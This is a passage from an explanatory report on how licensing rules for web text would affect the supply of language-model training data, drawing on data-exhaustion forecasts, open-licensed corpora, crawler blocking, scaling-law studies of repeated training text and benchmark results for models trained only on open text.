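That trend can't grow faster than the supply of chips and electricity allows, so they averaged it with a projection based on compute. Training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per weight per token, and a widely used scaling law sets the number of tokens at about 20 per weight. A run of C operations should therefore use D = √(20C/6) tokens, so four times the compute calls for twice the text. A run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations would need about 400 trillion tokens, roughly the stock they expect to exist when compute reaches that level. Their median date for developers using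 up the stock was 2028, with an 80 per cent chance that it would happen between 2026 and 2032.

Those dates apply if developers choose the model size that learns the most from a given amount of compute. Many prefer to train a smaller model on more text, because it costs less to run. Epoch AI calculates that the stock would run out by 2027 if developers used five times the recommended text per weight, and would have run out by 2025 if they used a hundred times. It did not run out by 2025, at least judging by models whose developers publish their numbers.

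### Training sets in 2026

Epoch AI also keeps a list of training-set sizes. GPT-3 was trained on about 0.4 trillion tokens in 2020 and Llama 3 on 15 trillion in April 2024. A year later, Meta's Llama 4 was trained on 30 trillion and Alibaba's Qwen3 on 36 trillion. Epoch lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 150 trillion but the smaller gpt-oss model, released the same day, at 23 trillion, and does not explain the gap.

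Since then the published sizes have stopped rising. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, released in June 2026, reports that a new model trained from scratch took 30 trillion tokens for pretraining and another 3.55 trillion for midtraining. A training set that held 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and grew 2.4-fold a year would have reached about 58 trillion by 2026. The companies with the strongest models mostly keep their totals secret, so some may be on that path or ahead of it. The period in which the forecast expected text to run out has begun, but the largest known runs use around a tenth of the 300 trillion tokens.

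The Microsoft figures also show more clearly what running out of text looks like. They list how much distinct text of each kind the company had and how many times, on average, the model was trained on it. Science and maths text from PDFs, web pages or other languages is counted in the subject rows.

| Kind of text | Distinct tokens available (trillions) | Average times seen |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 7.4 | 2.22 |
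| Science and engineering | 2.2 | 2.17 |
| Mathematics | 0.3 | 5.28 |
| Books and journals | 0.6 | 1.65 |
| Web PDFs | 2.7 | 0.53 |
| General web text | 8.1 | 0.55 |
| Other languages | 8.1 | 0.06 |

The total is 29.2 trillion distinct tokens, but the model saw at most about 17 trillion of them, and the rest of its 30 trillion training tokens were repeats. Microsoft ran short of good mathematical text while leaving nearly half its general web text unused. A rule that removed a third of the general web pages would have left enough to fill the same share of the training mixture, though perhaps with worse pages. If the rule had removed a third of the maths, Microsoft would have had to repeat the remainder more often or train on less maths.

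Microsoft's filtering also provides a check on the Epoch estimate. The company crawled about 1.2 trillion web pages. Removing adult sites, piracy sites and other unwanted material left 794 billion. Deleting exact copies left 423 billion, and deleting near-copies left about 190 billion, of which 73 billion were in English. The 190 billion total is not far from the 250 billion pages that Villalobos and colleagues started with, but Microsoft applied stricter quality standards. Its filters for general English text kept 4.6 billion pages, about 6 per cent of the English total. Including science and code pages, which were processed separately, would raise that share somewhat.

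People keep adding to the stock of text, but more slowly than the growth of the web suggests. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts Common Crawl at over 300 billion pages, with 3 to 5 billion more each month. Many of these are repeat captures of the same address, and when Microsoft kept only the latest copy of each page, about 100 billion remained. A growing share of new text also comes from machines. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that by August 2026 about one in four crawlable pages contained text that an AI had written or edited. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that the indexed web grows by between 0 and 10 per cent a year, far more slowly than training sets.

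### What the open collections contain

All of this text is public, but very little of it is openly licensed, meaning that it is in the public domain or its owner lets anyone reuse it for any purpose. A Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use or adaptation doesn't count.

The largest English collection of free-to-use text is the Common Pile, which Kandpal, Lester and colleagues assembled from 30 sources (*The Common Pile v0.1*, 2025). It holds 8 terabytes, or roughly 2 trillion tokens before filtering, at 4 bytes a token. Alibaba trained Qwen3 8B, a fairly small model, on 36 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues give a range of 2 to 5 bytes per token, but even at 2 bytes the collection would come to only 4 trillion tokens.

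The Common Pile contains a lot of institutional writing. American federal employees' work is in the public domain, so the collection includes government publications, regulatory filings and 40 million pages of court decisions. Patents going back to 1782 are its second-largest source. Open-access rules make research papers and medical articles available, and the free-software movement supplies code. The collection also includes British parliamentary debates, Wikipedia and other wikis, open textbooks, questions and answers from Stack Exchange, and transcripts of 1.1 million YouTube videos. Most of its older books date from before 1929.

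Text that is free to use includes little of what people write for each other without thinking about licences. Kandpal and colleagues list personal blogs, tutorials, hobbies and sports as poorly represented. There are also few modern novels and little recent journalism beyond outlets that publish under Creative Commons terms. These gaps affect how well a model handles everyday situations more than its knowledge of chemistry or law.

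*Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) is about as big as the Common Pile, with about 2 trillion tokens, but has much less English because it covers many languages, including some that rarely appear in training sets. KL3M has 1.35 trillion tokens and consists almost entirely of government documents. It excludes Wikipedia because its makers rejected "share-alike" licences, which require anyone who adapts a work to release the result on the same terms.

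Developers working in languages other than English have far less to choose from. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues, 2025) combines 41 sources into the largest openly licensed collection of German text, but its 154.56 billion tokens are less than a tenth of the Common Pile. Nearly four-fifths of the collection is out-of-copyright literature and historical newspapers, including one archive that starts in 1671, and only about 0.5% is scientific writing. A German model trained only on this collection would have plenty of text about imperial Germany to learn from and very little about modern engineering.

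Together, these collections contain less than 6 trillion tokens, even before allowing for overlap, which is large because they share many sources. More open text exists than anyone has collected so far, including code. Most of Microsoft's code came from GitHub, and the largest part of it, 4.5 trillion tokens, was the record of successive changes to programs. Openly licensed projects have such records too, but the Common Pile's list of sources doesn't include them. A developer who gathered them could add a good deal of text, though it would all be code.

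### Licences that are wrong or missing

Collectors must also discard text whose open licence is false. One cause is what Kandpal and colleagues call licence laundering, when someone reposts a work they don't own under a free licence. The team left out several sources for this reason, including OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers with unreliable licence records, and YouTube Commons, a set of video transcripts. They chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand for their own transcripts.

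Another cause is a licence that covers less than it seems to. Several popular training sets built from web pages, such as FineWeb and Dolma, carry an open licence, but it covers only the compilation, and each page still belongs to whoever wrote it. A web page may also display a Creative Commons notice that refers only to a photograph. To avoid such pages, the team searched 52 snapshots of Common Crawl for Creative Commons markers, then checked the 1,000 sites with the most text and kept only those whose licence covered all their content.

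Checks like these can shrink a collection considerably. When Gienapp and colleagues applied stricter rules on licensing and quality to the German part of Common Corpus, it fell from 112 billion tokens to 70 billion. They relied on libraries, universities and other established providers rather than auditing licences themselves. Almost a tenth of their collection comes from YouTube Commons and OpenAlex, so the Common Pile's standard would shrink it further.

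A strict opt-in rule would legally require this checking, and with billions of pages to check, the cheapest option would be to drop every page without proof that it can be used.

### Sites that block AI crawlers

Even without an opt-in rule, owners have been restricting the use of their text. Kandpal and colleagues mention that the number of sites blocking AI crawlers rose sharply from mid-2023. Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues measured these restrictions in *Consent in Crisis* (2024), an audit of 14,000 web domains used in common training sets. In a single year, owners fully closed off about 5 per cent of the tokens in C4, a widely used collection of web pages, and 28 per cent of those from its most important and actively maintained sources. A much larger share of C4, 45 per cent, came from sites whose terms of service restricted crawling.

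The overall share is low because most web text sits on sites that nobody maintains, and the owners who act tend to be those with the most valuable text, such as newspapers. Defaults may matter more from now on, because in July 2025 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites, announced it would block AI crawlers on new customers' sites unless the owner allowed them.

Microsoft's training run shows how much text a large developer can still gather while respecting these signals. The company announced that it had trained MAI-Thinking-1 on "commercially licensed data", but Willison (2026) found in the technical report that most of the web text came from Microsoft's own crawl. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), published for EU regulators, confirms that the training data includes protected material, but says that the company left out paywalled pages and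 sites that had opted out through robots.txt or similar controls. Microsoft also bought some books and journals from publishers. It still had 29.2 trillion distinct tokens under those restrictions, so an opt-out rule at current levels of blocking leaves a rich company with plenty of text.

A new AI company might have access to less text than an established one. Microsoft's crawler, Bingbot, collects pages for both search and training, so a site that blocks it entirely risks disappearing from Bing's results. Site owners can block a start-up's training-only crawler without that risk. Companies that copied the web before 2023 may also still have pages that have since been closed to crawlers, depending on whether the licensing rule covers old copies.

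### How much sooner the text runs out

A licensing rule that shrinks the stock brings its exhaustion forward, and the size of the shift is easy to work out. Suppose the largest training set today has D tokens, the usable stock is S, and training sets grow g-fold each year. They reach the stock after ln(S/D) / ln g years, where ln is the natural logarithm. If a rule divides the stock by a factor f, the wait falls by

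ln f / ln g years.

The shift depends only on the size of the cut and the speed of growth, because neither S, the size of the stock, nor D, the amount developers use now, appears in that expression.

The table shows two growth rates that Epoch AI has published for language models' training sets. Villalobos and colleagues found 2.4-fold a year, and the group's page on training-set trends gives 3.7-fold. The faster rate looks too high for the recent past, because training sets would have grown from Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens in April 2025 to about 300 trillion by the end of 2026.

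| Share of the stock lost | f | Sooner by, at 2.4-fold growth | Sooner by, at 3.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 3 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 45% | 1.8 | 8 months | 5 months |
| 90% | 10 | 2.6 years | 1.8 years |
| 98% | 50 | 4.5 years | 3.0 years |

The top two rows match the figures for C4. Blocking at the level Longpre and colleagues found would move the date by a few weeks. If courts agreed with Szpunar that a site's terms of use can reserve the rights to its text, an opt-out rule might move it by most of a year.

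An opt-in rule would be far harsher. If the Common Pile's 2 trillion tokens were the whole stock and repetition tripled their value, as in the Epoch estimate, developers would have about 6 trillion tokens instead of 300 trillion, a fiftyfold cut. That would move the median date for running out of text from 2028 back 4.5 years, to 2023 or 2024, so general developers would already have run out. The date fits Epoch's list, in which xAI trained Grok-1 on 6.2 trillion tokens in late 2023. Pooling every open collection and ignoring the overlap would reduce the cut to about seventeenfold and move the date back a little over three years instead of 4.5.

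These shifts depend on growth staying steady. If it slowed to 1.5-fold a year, a tenfold cut would cause a shift of 5.7 years instead of 2.6, because each doubling would take longer. The formula also leaves out new writing, but including it makes little difference. If the stock grew 5 per cent a year, the same cut at 2.4-fold growth would cause a shift of 2.8 years.

Progress doesn't stop as soon as developers run out of new text, because they can keep enlarging the model while the training set stays the same size. Epoch AI estimates that with a fixed 300 trillion tokens, enlarging the model could yield gains equivalent to up to about a hundredfold increase in compute before they level off. With 6 trillion tokens, the gains would level off much earlier, at a smaller model size.

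The exhaustion date matters little to developers of narrow models whose training sets aren't growing towards the limit. A firm can train on 40 million pages of American court decisions from the Common Pile without permission, though not on the summaries that Westlaw's editors add. For modern German scientific writing, the German Commons has under a billion openly licensed tokens, and a firm would need permission for the rest.

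## What repeated training text is worth

A developer who runs short of text can train on the same text again. Microsoft trained its model on each piece of mathematical text more than five times on average, and Epoch AI's estimate of 300 trillion usable tokens assumes that repetition roughly triples the amount of training the stock can support. If a fifth or tenth pass over the same text improved a model as much as new text would, a licensing rule could remove most of the stock without slowing general models much. Researchers have been measuring how much repetition helps since 2023, and several teams published more detailed experiments in 2026.

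### Why larger models need more text

Researchers compare training runs by their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text that it didn't see in training. One common unit is bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to store each byte of a text (about one English letter) after compressing it with the model's predictions. Lower is better, and the small models in these experiments mostly score around 1.

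The standard formula for loss has three parts:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights (parameters) in the model, and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants fitted to experimental results. E is the error that no model can remove, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training text gets longer.

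Compute is proportional to N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and a longer text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find the best split. They concluded that when the model doubles in size, the text should double too. To test this, they trained Chinchilla on the same compute budget as the earlier Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. The figure of 20 tokens per parameter in Epoch AI's forecast comes from these results. Earlier flagship models such as GPT-3 had only one or two, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

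A run that follows the rule is called compute-optimal, because it reaches the lowest loss for its training budget. Developers who want a smaller model that is cheap to run train on far more text than the rule calls for. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B was trained on about 4,500 tokens for each of its roughly 8 billion parameters. For the largest models, even 20 tokens per parameter is a lot of text. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) calculate from the Chinchilla results that a model with a trillion parameters needs about 21 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion parameters needs 216 trillion.

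### The four-epoch result of 2023

The Chinchilla formula assumes that a model trains on each token once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of repetition by training more than 400 models, with up to 8.7 billion parameters, and replacing fresh text with repeats while keeping the compute the same. One of the largest models, trained four times on 44 billion tokens, finished with a loss only 0.5 per cent higher than that of a model the same size trained once on 178 billion different tokens. In smaller models, training for up to four epochs, or full passes over the text, made no significant difference to scores on 19 language tasks.

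To describe what happens after that, they replaced D in the formula with an effective amount of text:

D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−r/R\*))

U is the number of unique tokens, r is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R\* is a constant estimated at about 15. With four epochs, the three repeats count for as much as about 2.7U tokens of new text. With sixteen epochs, the fifteen repeats count for about 9.5U. However many times the model sees the text, the total, including the first pass, can't exceed about 16U.

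The formula overstates the value of text repeated many times, because under it an extra epoch never does harm. In practice, a model trained on the same text too many times starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting other text, which is called overfitting. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in runs of 44 epochs, where the loss began to rise partway through training.

They also found that Python code could replace up to half of the training text without lowering the models' scores on language tasks. They suggest doubling a collection by adding code and then training on it four times, which would yield eight times as many tokens with little loss in performance. Under an opt-in rule, the Common Pile's size already includes part of that gain because the collection contains code.

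### The value of a repeated token

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition by asking how much fresh text would have produced the same loss. In one run, a model with 59 million parameters trained twice on 25 billion tokens. Its loss matched what they would expect from a single pass over 46.2 billion fresh tokens. The first pass accounts for 25 billion of those, so the 25 billion repeated tokens were worth about 21.2 billion fresh ones, or 0.85 each. They call this fraction η (eta):

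η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)

U is again the number of unique tokens, D counts every token the model saw, including repeats, and U_eq is the amount of fresh text that would give the same loss. If η is 1, repeats are as good as fresh text, and if it is 0, they are worthless. η is hard to measure precisely. In the same example, a change in loss of 0.002 bits per byte, about the size of the random difference between two runs, would move η anywhere from 0.63 to 1.12.

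In their main experiment, they trained models of five sizes, from 23 million to 361 million parameters, on web text, with 5 to 300 training tokens per parameter and up to 16 epochs. Across these settings, a token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. Tokens in later epochs were worth less, especially when the model had little text for its size. After eight epochs, the average repeated token was worth about 0.65 fresh tokens in models with 300 tokens per parameter, but nothing in models with 5.

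Chai and Xiong define the critical epoch count as the point where the average repeated token is worth half a fresh one. It follows

R_c ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

and hardly depends on the size of the model. Up to 20 tokens per parameter, the measured count is four to five epochs. At 300 it is ten to twelve.

These counts give a multiplier for the stock of text. A developer who stops after five epochs has repeated the text four times, each at half the value of new text, so the collection is worth about three times its size. With 300 tokens per parameter, the same calculation gives a multiplier of roughly six. These experiments broadly support the factor of three in Epoch AI's forecast.

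### The cost of repetition

Chai and Xiong also compared each repeated run with a run of the same length on entirely fresh text. The difference in loss, in bits per byte, follows

excess loss = 0.0203 × z^1.07, where z = (R − 1) × N/U

R is the number of epochs, and N counts all the parameters, including those that turn tokens into numbers. The penalty for repetition rises almost in proportion to the number of extra epochs and the size of the model, and falls as the amount of unique text increases.

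For a model with 0.3 billion parameters and 1 billion unique tokens, z is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 at four epochs, and the excess loss is about 0.018. At eight epochs, z is 7 × 0.3 = 2.1, and the excess loss is about 0.045. The average repeat is worth more than half a fresh token at four epochs, where the critical epoch count is about five, and less than half at eight, where it is about six.

In a separate set of runs, a model with about 250 million parameters improved by 0.088 when it trained on 4 billion fresh tokens instead of 1 billion. Training four times on the same 1 billion improved it by 0.077, or 87 per cent as much. The shortfall of 0.012 is somewhat smaller than the 0.017 that the formula gives for a model of that size, so the formula is approximate even for small models.

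Since z depends on the ratio of parameters to unique tokens, doubling the model raises the penalty for repetition as much as halving the text does. This also explains why earlier studies disagreed about whether large models tolerate repetition. When Chai and Xiong gave every model the same 1 billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When they scaled the text with the model, the best number stayed near four at every size. A licensing rule would hold the supply of text roughly fixed while developers kept building larger models, so the first result is the relevant one.

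### Does a fixed pool limit the size of a useful model?

If repeated text helps less as models grow, then beyond some size a larger model should be no better. Chai and Xiong used their fitted formulas to calculate the best model for a given amount of unique text, assuming unlimited compute. With 0.5 billion tokens, it has 164 million parameters and trains for 5.3 epochs. With 1 billion tokens, it has 297 million parameters and trains for 5.6 epochs. Any further compute raises the loss, whether the developer spends it on a larger model or on more epochs. Doubling the text allows a model about 1.8 times as large and nearly four times as much useful compute.

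The limit is less firm because the calculation covers only runs with at least five training tokens per parameter. In the separate runs on 1 billion tokens, Chai and Xiong trained models outside that range, and the best loss kept falling as the models grew, from 0.999 at about 250 million parameters to 0.979 at 1 billion and 0.964 at 2 billion, the largest size they tried.

A larger model was still a poor substitute for more text. The model with 2 billion parameters reached its 0.964 after four epochs on 1 billion tokens. With the same amount of compute, a model an eighth of that size reached 0.936 after eight epochs on 4 billion tokens.

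Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, also found that larger models could help. They added an overfitting penalty to the Chinchilla formula, built on the same ratio that Chai and Xiong later used. Their law implies that beyond a certain budget a developer should build a larger model and train it for fewer epochs. They tested this with 500 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of compute. The Chinchilla formula gave a model with 700 million parameters trained for ten epochs, the 2023 formula gave 950 million parameters and seven epochs, and their law gave 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. The 2.2-billion-parameter model had the lowest loss and the best results on 19 language tasks.

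Muennighoff and colleagues had recommended the opposite, smaller models and more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the constants in the 2023 formula. Muennighoff and colleagues had taken the constants from Hoffmann's experiments instead of fitting them to their own, and those constants described their single-epoch runs poorly. When Lovelace and colleagues refitted the constants to the 2023 runs, the two analyses agreed.

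The point at which a larger model becomes worse also depends on the training method. Chai and Xiong trained their models without weight decay, a standard setting that pulls a model's weights towards zero and so discourages memorising. Lovelace and colleagues found that weight decay ten times stronger than usual cut the overfitting penalty by about 70 per cent, but gave slightly worse results when the text isn't repeated. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) found that the best setting was 30 times the usual one. With it, loss kept falling as the model grew, even though the text stayed the same. Good methods may therefore remove the point at which larger models become worse, within the range of sizes that researchers have tested.

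### The floor that the text sets

Even if larger models keep improving, their gains shrink as they approach a limit that depends on the amount of text. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimated this limit by training models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100 to 400 million unique tokens. They tuned the training method separately for each combination of model size and amount of text.

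According to the Chinchilla formula, having less text should cost every model the same, because text and size are in separate terms. In these experiments it cost large models more. Xu and colleagues therefore proposed a formula called SoftQ, which combines the two terms:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

The scarcer of the two, parameters or text, has the larger effect, and the constant ρ sets how sharply the balance shifts from one to the other. When the team fitted the formulas to the three smaller pools and predicted the results for the largest, SoftQ's typical error was 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla formula and 0.033 for the 2023 formula.

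Setting the model size to infinity in SoftQ gives the lowest loss a pool of text can support:

floor = 0.306 + 2.249 × U^(−0.125)

with U in billions of tokens. This loss is measured per token, so the figures aren't comparable with bits per byte. For 100 million tokens the floor is about 3.31, and the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, had already reached 3.35. An infinitely large model would gain only another 0.04 or so. Doubling the text to 200 million tokens would lower the floor by 0.25, about six times as much.

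### Getting more from the same text

Xu and colleagues also tried to get more out of each token by adding a second task to ordinary training. They hid random words in each passage and had the model predict the next word from what was left. A model that can't rely on every detail of a passage is less likely to memorise it. The method needs extra compute but no extra text, and for pools of 200 to 400 million tokens it was worth as much as 1.28 to 1.34 times the unique text.

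A gain of that size would offset a rule that removed a little under a quarter of the text, but it would do little against an opt-in rule that removed 98 per cent. The evidence that repeating text improves practical ability is also weak. The 1.4-billion-parameter model rose from 45 per cent to 55 per cent on a yes-or-no reading test, but guessing scores 50 per cent.

Diffusion language models, which learn by filling in hidden words throughout a passage instead of predicting it from left to right, seemed at first to gain much more from repeated text. Ni and colleagues estimated from about 24,000 training runs that a diffusion model with 10 billion parameters could train on a trillion tokens for about 1,100 epochs before its loss began to rise. These models need two to five times as much text as ordinary models when they see it only once, so their advantage appears only with heavy repetition.

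Xu and colleagues found that most of the diffusion models' advantage came from comparing them with badly tuned ordinary models. At 257 million parameters and the usual weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42, respectively. The two loss measures aren't strictly equivalent, but the large gap disappeared.

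How a developer arranges the repeats also matters. Chai and Xiong found that repeating each portion of the text many times in a row raised loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spreading the repeats over separate epochs. That is ten times the increase in loss from eight epochs in the worked example. Splitting the repeated text into different tokens each time helped at eight epochs or more and hurt at four or fewer.

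After 16 epochs, a small model trained on GitHub code performed much worse than it had at its peak, while one trained on books had not got worse at all. Predictable text, such as code, seems to lose its value faster when repeated, which limits how far a developer could extend a pool of training data by adding free code.

### A dispute about large models

All these results come from models far smaller than the ones companies sell, and the teams disagree about how to extend them to larger models. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) fitted a formula to models with 14 million to 600 million parameters. Like the 2023 formula, theirs limits how much repetition can add, but their limit falls as the model grows and as the unique text per parameter increases.

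With the constants fitted by Qin and colleagues and 20 unique tokens per parameter, repetition can make a collection worth at most about five times its size for a 600-million-parameter model, about three times at 3 billion parameters, and 1.6 times at 70 billion. They conclude that the four-epoch rule holds only for models with around 3 billion parameters and a compute-optimal amount of text. Larger models should repeat text fewer times.

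Chai and Xiong found almost the reverse. In their runs, the value of a repeated token hardly depended on model size and rose with the number of tokens per parameter. They suggest two possible reasons for the conflict. The first is that Qin and colleagues estimated the value of repeats from a fitted formula, whereas Chai and Xiong measured it directly using runs on fresh text. When extra text improves a model only slightly, a small error in the formula causes a large error in the estimated value. Chai and Xiong found no consistent trend when they applied the fitted method to their own runs. The second possible reason is weight decay, which Qin and colleagues tuned and Chai and Xiong left out.

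The direct measurements seem more trustworthy, partly because a formula like Qin's can't represent a repeated run that ends up worse than a single epoch on the same text. About a quarter of the runs that Chai and Xiong could check ended up worse in this way. But Qin and colleagues, unlike Chai and Xiong, tested whether loss predicts performance on practical benchmarks. It did so equally well for fresh, repeated and reworded text, at least in small models.

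For a general developer, the dispute is over whether repeating a limited pool of text makes it worth about three times its size or much less. Nobody has published a comparison large enough to settle it. The 2023 study still has the largest models in this group of studies, at 8.7 billion parameters, about the size of Qwen3 8B.

### Which models reach the limit first

The table assumes that an opt-in rule leaves developers with the Common Pile's 2 trillion tokens. For each model size, the number of epochs is the amount of text that Ni and colleagues calculate for a compute-optimal model, divided by 2 trillion. The table then applies Chai and Xiong's cost formula.

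| Parameters | Tokens needed (trillions) | Epochs over 2 trillion tokens | Excess loss (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 billion | 1.5 | Less than 1 | None |
| 175 billion | 3.7 | 1.9 | 0.001 |
| 520 billion | 11.0 | 5.5 | 0.024 |
| 1 trillion | 21.2 | 10.6 | 0.11 |

The formula comes from models thousands of times smaller than those in the bottom row, so the last column is only a rough guide, but the pattern is more reliable. Repetition does almost no harm until the model becomes too large for the pool. The harm then grows quickly, because a larger model needs more epochs and each one harms it more. An excess of 0.11 is about three times the improvement that Chai and Xiong got by making a model eight times larger on a fixed pool. A developer could avoid the harm by training for fewer epochs, but the model would then have too little text for its size.

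By this measure, the limit would barely affect small general models. Alibaba would have to train on the Common Pile 18 times to give Qwen3 8B its 36 trillion training tokens. Because the model is so small relative to the pool, the formula gives an excess loss of about 0.001. This is again an extrapolation, since Chai and Xiong's grid stops at 16 epochs and 300 tokens per parameter.

The estimate also doesn't account for the kinds of text missing from the pool. In all these experiments, the repeated and fresh text came from the same source, such as a general crawl of the web, so the formulas measure the effect of having less text of the same kind. An opt-in rule would also change the mix of text, and training on a patent 18 times doesn't show a model what people write about gardening. Repetition can replace lost quantity much better than lost variety, so the table understates the harm to general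 models of every size.

Narrow models can run into the same limit if their field has little text. The limit depends on the number of unique tokens per parameter, so a model with 10 million parameters and 200 million tokens is as constrained as one with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens. The German Commons has under a billion tokens of scientific writing, which by Chai and Xiong's estimate would support a model of at most about 300 million parameters, less than a twentieth the size of Qwen3 8B.

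Some languages have even less text. Muennighoff and colleagues give 100 million tokens as a realistic figure for Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian after filtering. With that much text, they got the lowest loss from models with 20 to 60 times as many parameters and epochs as a compute-optimal single pass would use. These models had roughly 140 million to 420 million parameters and took about 7,000 times as much compute as the single pass. A developer might be willing to use that much compute on such a small model, but could not build a large model from the same text.

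Developers of search tools face the problem too. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026) studies models that match queries to relevant passages. It proposes fitting scaling laws to the lowest loss a run reaches instead of to the whole learning curve, because the lowest loss varies less with the training settings.

A narrow developer can often borrow text from outside its field, an option a general developer lacks. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) studies models trained on one plentiful kind of text and other, scarce kinds. The developer repeats the scarce text within a much larger body of fresh material. Chai and Xiong found that repeating only part of the training text did about a quarter of the harm that their formula for full repetition would suggest. A Basque model could therefore learn much of what it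 needs from other languages and train on the Basque text several times.

Developers who adapt a finished general model can repeat their own text even more freely. Ai2 fine-tuned Olmo 3 for two epochs on more than 2 million examples, and Meta used several epochs for Llama 3. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, for examples with long written-out reasoning, repeating a small set works better than adding new examples. With their methods, Kim and colleagues needed 17.5 times less mathematical text than ordinary continued training would have. But all of these developers still depend on a general base model.

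## Models trained with and without unlicensed text

Other teams have trained similar models with and without unlicensed text. This tests what a model loses when whole kinds of writing are removed from its training data, which the repetition experiments don't show. The results depend a good deal on which text the teams removed and which abilities they tested.

### Comma, trained only on open text

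Kandpal and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models, both called Comma, on the Common Pile to find out whether it could be used to train a capable model. They trained one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion.

The team first removed non-English text, badly scanned pages, toxic passages and near-duplicates from the collection. About 460 billion tokens remained, less than a quarter of what the raw size suggests. Code accounts for about four-fifths of the loss, because the team kept only well-documented programs in common languages. At the 2.4-fold annual growth in training data that Epoch AI found, a developer who needed text this clean would run out more than a year and a half earlier than the Common Pile's raw size implies.

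To decide how much of each source to use, the team then trained a small model on each large source alone and found that a source's size was a poor guide to its quality. Patents were the largest source after cleaning, but they supplied only 4 per cent of the training tokens. One set of research papers supplied 27 per cent and Stack Exchange 13 per cent. Comma 1T went through most of the better sources six times. For Comma 2T the team ran the same mixture twice, so the model saw some sources up to 16 times. They consider that too much repetition and expect a mixture designed for 2 trillion tokens to do better.

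The table compares Comma 1T with five older models of the same size, each trained on 1 trillion tokens that included unlicensed text. It also includes Qwen3 8B, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens. MMLU has exam questions in many subjects, and ARC-Challenge has school science questions. HumanEval and MBPP are sets of short programming problems, and a model counts as solving a problem if any of its ten attempts works. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, and PIQA tests whether it can pick the practical way to do a physical task.

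| Test (per cent) | Comma 1T | Five older models | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 52.8 | 42.8 to 50.8 | 57.2 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 27.8 to 45.2 | 77.0 |
| HumanEval | 36.5 | 11.1 to 27.6 | 94.5 |
| MBPP | 35.5 | 15.9 to 33.9 | 67.5 |
| HellaSwag | 62.6 | 70.3 to 77.6 | 77.0 |
| PIQA | 70.8 | 76.0 to 78.0 | 78.2 |
| Average of all 11 tests | 54.7 | 48.6 to 54.5 | 71.3 |

Comma 1T matched the older models on average, but only because of its programming scores. Without the programming benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP, its average was 58.9, about a point behind four of the five older models. Comma 2T averaged 57.4, ahead of Llama 2 and slightly behind DeepSeekLLM, at 58.8. Its HellaSwag score rose only to 64.4, while the other models trained on 2 trillion tokens scored between 73 and 76.

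HellaSwag is the clearest case of a loss that more training doesn't fix. Qwen3 8B, with 36 times as much training, did no better on it than the best of the 2023 models. Comma's training data seems to lack the right kind of text, such as blogs, tutorials and hobby pages, which are scarce in the Common Pile.

Kandpal and colleagues warn against reading much into the gap between Comma and Qwen3 because the training budgets are so different. That is a fair caution when judging the quality of the text. But the difference in budget is part of the effect of a licensing rule, because Alibaba could find 36 trillion tokens and a developer limited to open text could not. Comma's results show that a token of open text is about as useful for training as a token from the collections developers used in 2023, but not that there are enough open tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a single pass over 460 billion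 tokens suits a model of about 23 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

### Nine collections under one recipe

Comma and competing models differ in their training settings as well as their training text. Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *open-sci-ref-0.02*, removed the difference in settings by training the same design in the same way on nine collections of text. They trained models of four sizes, from 0.13 to 1.7 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. Six of the collections have mixed or unspecified licences. The other three are the English part of Common Corpus, the mixture used to train Comma, and MixtureVitae, a newer collection that adds synthetic and reasoning text.

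The team averaged the models' scores on 11 tests of language understanding. Among the largest models, those trained on Nvidia's Nemotron-CC-HQ scored highest, with 64 per cent, followed by DCLM with 59 and FineWeb-Edu with 57. All three are carefully filtered web collections. MixtureVitae and another web collection, HPLT, scored 56, and two older collections, SlimPajama and the Pile, scored 55 and 54. Comma's mixture scored 50 and Common Corpus 47.

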